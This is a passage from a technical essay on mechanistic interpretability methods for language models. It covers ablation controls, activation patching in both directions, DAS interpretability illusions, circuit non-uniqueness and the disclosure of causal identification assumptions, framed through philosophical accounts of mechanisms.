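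So the selected units clearly matter as a group, but it is less clear that they matter because of what the recording detected. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the comparison picked out some units because their values are unusually large, and that setting these units to 0 would have broken the model whatever they had to do with language. A few units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance.

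Size alone can't put a unit in the top 1%, which weakens the first part of this explanation. Multiplying a unit's values by 20 multiplies both the difference between its means and the standard error by 20, so t stays the same. Very large units could still be in the top 1% if they respond reliably to sentences.

The second part is harder to answer, because the output can depend on a unit without depending on how that unit responds to the input. Suppose a unit u equals 20 + d, where d is 0 or 1 depending on the input, and the output is 2d if u is above 10 and 0 otherwise. The unit responds to the input, rising from 20 to 21 when d changes from 0 to 1. Setting u to 0 when d is 1 changes the output from 2 to 0. But setting u to 20 when d is 1, or to 21 when d is 0, has no effect, because both values are above 10.

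A study that records such a unit and then sets it to 0 would count it as relevant on both tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues' random control doesn't rule this out, because very large units are rare and a random draw would usually contain few of them. In Gemma-2B, ablating a random 0.5% of the units lowered the average score by less than a point, while ablating a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. One of the larger draws may have happened to include units essential to the model's performance.

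A better control would ablate units whose activations are equally large but don't distinguish sentences from non-words. An experimenter could also replace each selected unit's activation on sentences with its average on non-words, which would remove the response to sentences but keep the constant part of the activation.

It is also unclear whether the units specialize in language. In people, damage to the brain's language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that models show no such separation, because a model that can't process sentences can't do any task posed in words. Hanna and colleagues' circuits aren't evidence of a single language network either. The median overlap between circuits for two grammar or vocabulary tasks was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely higher than the 0.11 between those circuits and circuits for tasks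 such as tracking objects or comparing years. However, the grammar and vocabulary circuits did somewhat better on one another's tasks than on those other tasks.

Later studies have used narrower contrasts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies the same kind of search to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which removes the most obvious difference between ordinary words and invented ones. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. It chose them by multiplying each unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to it, so the selection already partly reflected whether the unit mattered. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 models ablating the English units did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese. The asymmetry between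 the languages reversed under another measure of importance.

The least favorable evidence comes from a follow-up by some of the original team. AlKhamissi and colleagues had also looked for units that respond to difficult arithmetic or to stories about false beliefs, but ablating them had convincing effects in only a few models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested these two contrasts in 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, five of which also process images. The researchers ablated the 1% of units that the contrast ranked highest, the 1% with the lowest activation, or a random 1%.

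Ablating the highest-ranked units did not lower accuracy significantly more than either control. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the units with the lowest activation lowered accuracy the most. Ablating the units found with arithmetic affected answers to questions about people's beliefs more than ablating the units found with stories about beliefs did.

These units may be the closest match to component b that anyone has found by recording a large model, but they could also be like e₁. If other units can do the same work, ablating the top 1% would do little damage even though those units normally contribute. To tell which is true, Jamaa and colleagues would have to ablate the top units together with their likely substitutes, or set the top units to the values they take on the false-belief stories while the model reads something else.

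## Whether a prompt contrast can serve as half of a test for circuit membership

If a researcher patches a component's value from one prompt into a run on another and the output changes, she already has the evidence that the top-down half of Craver's test supplies, without needing to record the component separately. Patching in an identical value would not have changed the output, so the component's value must differ between the two prompts. She chose both prompts and left the weights alone, so only the change of prompt can have caused that difference.

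### What two patches show

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Noising inserts a value from the contrasting prompt into a run where the model does the task, to see whether the behavior breaks. Denoising inserts a value from the original prompt into the contrasting run, to see whether the behavior returns. Together, the two patches can supply all four results in Craver and colleagues' matched experiments. This works as follows for a head in the "John" and "Alice" contrast, provided the model favors "Mary" on the "John" prompt.

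| Result | How patching supplies it |
|---|---|
| Inhibition | Inserting the head's "Alice" value into the "John" run weakens the preference for "Mary" |
| Stimulation | Inserting the head's "John" value into the "Alice" run makes the model favor "Mary" |
| Recording | Neither patch could have had an effect if the head's two values were equal |
| Matching | Both inserted values are ones that the head takes on these prompts |

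Neuroscientists seldom intervene on exactly what they recorded. *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, a book chapter on how scientists find the parts of mechanisms, discusses two studies of how monkeys feel a vibration on the hand. One team recorded single neurons, while another stimulated clusters of neurons and hoped that most were of the right type. Patching a head replaces its output on one prompt with its output on another, so the experimenter changes the same output she would have recorded.

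Zero-ablating a component can change the output even if the component's activation is the same on both prompts, as with component c in the toy network. Zero may also lie outside the range of values that the two prompts produce.

Separate recordings are still useful when a patch has no effect, because they show whether the component did not respond to the contrast or responded without affecting the output.

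Requiring that both noising and denoising a component have an effect can exclude components that are necessary for the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination of the two words. The contrasting prompts are pairs of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head doesn't, because the word in the position of "Peace" is still random and the neuron needs both words.

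When either of two components can do the job alone, as e₁ and e₂ can in the toy network, the results reverse, and only denoising has an effect. Craver and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a component that fails them may still belong to the circuit. A narrower contrast can also help a component pass. If the experimenter replaces "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", denoising the head supplies the one missing word, and the head passes both the noising and denoising tests.

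### What a patch can miss or invent

Patching between two prompts misses standing conditions, as it missed component c. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with Merkel or Biden, but not components that establish that the answer should be a country. A researcher could find those by changing one prompt so that its answer is no longer a country.

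The opposite error can occur because a patched run combines activations from two prompts. The matching condition checks one component at a time, so it doesn't test whether the combination ever occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a pair of activations, treated as a point, always stays within a distance of 1 from some center. Measured from that center, one run has the values (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Copying the first run's first value into the second run gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so never occurs naturally, although each value does on its own.

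Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced internal states that differed measurably from natural ones. They call the difference harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and pernicious if it activates a route that ordinary runs don't use. They stress that the same difference can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. For example, a change that would invalidate a claim about one neuron may not invalidate a claim about what its whole layer computes.

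For instance, suppose two heads, h₁ and h₂, always have equal values, and a later neuron computes max(0, h₁ − h₂). The neuron is 0 in every ordinary run. Patching h₁ from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 0 makes the neuron 1, and if the neuron feeds the output, h₁ appears to have an effect it never has in ordinary runs. The reverse patch, from 1 to 0 while h₂ stays at 1, leaves the neuron at 0, so an experimenter who patched in both directions would notice the mismatch. That check doesn't always work, as a later example shows.

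### Tests that succeed in different contexts

Baumgartner and Casini argue that a component can pass all of Craver and colleagues' tests even if the input never influences the output through it. In their counterexample, the input affects the component in one background context, and the component affects the output only in others. Sentence templates can serve as such contexts.

Suppose a model completes sentences like the Mary-and-John one in three templates. Let r be 1 if the giver's name repeats an earlier name and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if the model picks the recipient. One head, o, always equals r. The researcher wants to know whether another head, h, belongs to the circuit.

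| Template | Value of h in ordinary runs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | y = 1 if o and h are both 1 |
| B | Always 0 | y = 1 if o or h is 1 |
| C | Equal to r | y = o |

In ordinary runs, y equals r in every template, so the model does the task perfectly. The researcher runs one experiment on each template:

- **Inhibition in template A.** A name repeats, and she sets h to 0. The output drops from 1 to 0.
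- **Stimulation in template B.** No name repeats, and she sets h to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1.
- **Recording in template C.** She introduces a repeated name. The head goes from 0 to 1, and the model picks out the recipient.

The values match because h is 0 or 1 throughout, so h passes every test. But repetition never affects the output through h, because the head doesn't respond to repetition in templates A and B and doesn't affect the output in template C.

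This table differs from Baumgartner and Casini's version in one entry. In their second context, the output depends on the component alone, so a model built that way would never do the task in template B. With that version, researchers could avoid the problem by discarding templates that the model gets wrong, but this doesn't help once the entry is changed.

Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to keep the context fixed, block the other route and then change the input. If the researcher holds o constant, changing r does not change y in any of the three templates, which correctly shows that nothing passes through h.

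Patching between two prompts from the same template meets both requirements. The original prompt stays in place, so o keeps its original value, and h receives the value it would have had with a different r. In templates A and B, this is the value h already had. In template C it is a new value, but the output doesn't depend on it. The patch therefore doesn't change the output in any template.

The false result returns if she patches across templates. Copying h from template A into a template B sentence with no repeated name changes h from 0 to 1 and also changes the output. But the difference in h came from the change of template, not from repetition. Replacing h with an average over several templates can produce the same false result.

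Such a head may be rare, but Rai and colleagues found that circuits often depend on wording. Recording heads on one set of sentences and ablating them on another is therefore risky. Wang and colleagues avoided this risk in their main test of the S-inhibition heads by taking the new values from a version of the same sentence.

### Directions that matter only when someone patches them

Researchers often patch only part of a component, because the information they want may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds, through training, a direction in a model's activations along which patching produces a chosen output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can pass a patching test by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

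Their toy network has three hidden units:

H₁ = x, H₂ = 0, H₃ = x

y = 0 × H₁ + 2 × H₂ + 1 × H₃

The output always equals the input x. H₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output. H₂ never varies, although changing it could affect the output. H₃ alone carries x to the output.

Now suppose that an experimenter treats the sum s = H₁ + H₂ as her component. Patching along this direction changes s but leaves the difference d = H₁ − H₂ alone. With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and s is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and s is 5. If she raises s to 5 in the first run and keeps d at 1, the units become (3, 2, 1), and

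y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The network gives the output it would have given for an input of 5. The reverse patch also works. Lowering s to 1 in the second run gives (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1. So s passes in both directions, with matched values, on a single pair of inputs. But H₂ is 0 in every ordinary run, and the patches set it to 2 and −2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the Mary-and-John circuit. Patching along this direction still seems to change the position signal. They expect to find such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

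They call this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and treat these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Their point is easiest to see if we rewrite the toy network using s and d. Since 2 × H₂ equals s − d,

y = s − d + H₃

In an ordinary run, all three terms equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. Under this description, s affects the output every time, and d cancels its effect.

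Both descriptions predict the same output for every input and every patch, so measuring outputs can't distinguish them. Blocking the other routes doesn't distinguish them either. If the experimenter changes the input while holding H₃ fixed, the output doesn't change, so nothing passes through H₁ and H₂. If she holds d and H₃ fixed, she repeats the original patch, and s seems to carry the whole effect. Baumgartner and Casini's remedy therefore works only after she has chosen which variables to use.

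Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLP layers really contain pairs of pathways that cancel perfectly, which is a good reason to prefer their description. Anyone can construct such a pair by combining a unit that varies but has no effect on the output with one that can affect the output but stays constant, so finding a pair reveals little about what the network learned.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching in the MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model is 91.6% accurate on the ordinary task. Makelov and colleagues relied on how far the patch reduced the logit difference, but a patch can reduce the difference a lot without changing which name has the higher logit.

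A simple check is to compare the effect of patching one part of a state with the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. In the toy network, copying both H₁ and H₂ from the second run into the first has no effect, while patching s alone raises the output by 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect, as d does here by lowering the output by 4.

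In real models, patching a learned direction can have a much larger effect than replacing the entire state. On movie reviews, patching one direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) just before the output of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects, and training it to match the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess. A learned direction with a large effect is therefore weak evidence of circuit membership unless the researcher also reports the effect of replacing the whole state. Patching whole heads avoids this problem, but it can still create unnatural combinations of heads.

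### More than one circuit can pass

Even when every patch is sound, the results may not identify a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. On one task, XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly. When they started instead from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activations, they found 159 perfect matches.

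An exhaustive search like this isn't feasible in a language model, but the same ambiguity can arise. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as two different circuits each keeping nearly all of the full model's performance on a task. In the strong form, the two circuits also share few connections.

The reverse problem is that one circuit may serve several tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between any two tasks' circuits in Google's Gemma-2 models, for circuits made of whole components and found with EAP-IG. The circuits for Boolean logic and for indirect-object sentences were identical, so a component can belong to the indirect-object circuit without doing anything specific to indirect objects. Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe growing evidence that models reuse components across tasks. Circuits made of individual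 neurons overlapped much less, by at most 0.19 in every model, except for those of two closely related question-answering tasks.

These findings weaken the two-way test less than they seem to, because it tests components one at a time rather than as a set. If two heads can each do the same job, a circuit needs only one of them and the choice is arbitrary, but denoising finds both. Fixing the prompts, the score, the direction of patching and a threshold gives a single list of components. Those components may not be enough to do the task if everything else is removed, and dividing the model into different parts would give a different list.

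*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't expect a single correct way to divide a model into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and the best level depends on what they want to explain or control. This is a reasonable response to the difference between heads and neurons, but it is less helpful for choosing between H₃ and s, because both are descriptions at the same level and make the same predictions.

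### What researchers leave unstated

Each of these problems corresponds to an assumption that a paper could state, but Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability papers rarely state them. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a particular causal claim. For example, a large patching effect supports the claim that a head normally carries a signal only if the patch doesn't activate a route that the model doesn't normally use.

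Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how the team resolved disagreements, offered a score such as faithfulness where an argument for the causal claim was needed. Activation patching papers did this least often, in 2 of 7 cases by the stricter count.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find a section in the main text. A separate audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no dedicated section, though six papers partly discussed their assumptions. That audit had only one coder. In the larger audit, the two coders agreed on just 57% of papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions.

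The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if any failed. For the Mary-and-John circuit, they list three assumptions: the circuit contains every relevant route, patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and the logit difference captures the behavior. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing a concern about parallel routes, which is unfair because Makelov and colleagues raised that concern a year later.

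A researcher making a claim about a single head doesn't need to establish that she has found every route, but she still has to assume that her patch didn't create the route she reports.

### Three ways to report the result

What a paper should report also depends on what its authors think circuit membership is. Three views of membership lead to different reports on the S-inhibition heads.

| View of membership | Role of the prompt contrast | What the paper would report |
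|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Supplies the change whose effect the heads carry | The prompt pairs, what differs between them, patches in both directions on the same pairs, and a claim limited to that contrast |
| Non-causal constitution | One attempt to change the behavior without changing the heads | The proposed set, every attempt to separate it from the behavior, and any attempt that succeeded |
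| Best explanation | One result that membership might explain | Each result, the rival explanations, and the experiments that exclude them |

The mediation view requires the least beyond current practice. Under it, Wang and colleagues could write that the S-inhibition heads mediate much of the effect of reversing the two roles, in these templates, as measured by the logit difference. They would list standing conditions separately, with ablation as the evidence. The drawback is that this view omits Craver's non-causal relation between part and whole.

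A researcher who wants to keep that relation can adopt Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling account and treat prompt contrasts as indirect evidence. Each contrast is then another attempt to separate the behavior from the proposed set, so the report needs to include negative results. The account also excludes standing conditions. Baumgartner and Casini exclude a bicycle's bottom bracket because it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement, and the same reasoning would exclude a component whose value never changes.

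*Manipulationist New Mechanism* proposes inferring membership when it best explains the result of an individual experiment. Suppose that blocking a worm's touch neuron stops it from turning when someone touches its head. One possible explanation is that the neuron's firing is part of the turning. The experiment supports this explanation, but a better one can defeat it. Recording the neuron while the worm turns gives separate support, which can be defeated in the same way, so no combination of experiments has a special status.

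This view also allows for experiments that never look inside the system. In the vibration research, scientists compared neural recordings with what people reported feeling. In studies of motion perception, monkeys first had to learn to signal which way a pattern of dots was moving, and the neural results would have made no sense without that training. Craver and colleagues' conditions don't mention such evidence. Williams and colleagues likewise urge interpretability researchers to study unusual cases and patterns of failure in a model's behavior, both before and while they study its internals.

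Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with their sentence about Mary's good day. The model's score dropped, as we would expect if the model discards names that occur twice. The result therefore supports a circuit with heads that detect repetition, even though it came only from prompts and predictions.

The abductive view's weakness is that mediation could also explain the patching results. If the S-inhibition heads merely carry a signal from the prompt to the name movers, patching them will have the same effect as if they constitute part of the behavior. The chapter's method therefore needs a reason beyond patching to prefer constitution, and the mediation view is the safer default for papers that rely on prompt contrasts.

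Researchers studying a circuit can still borrow the practice of listing rival explanations. For the duplicate-token heads, one rival explanation is that the induction heads supply nearly all of the position signal. Patching only the duplicate-token heads, between sentences from the same template, would test this.
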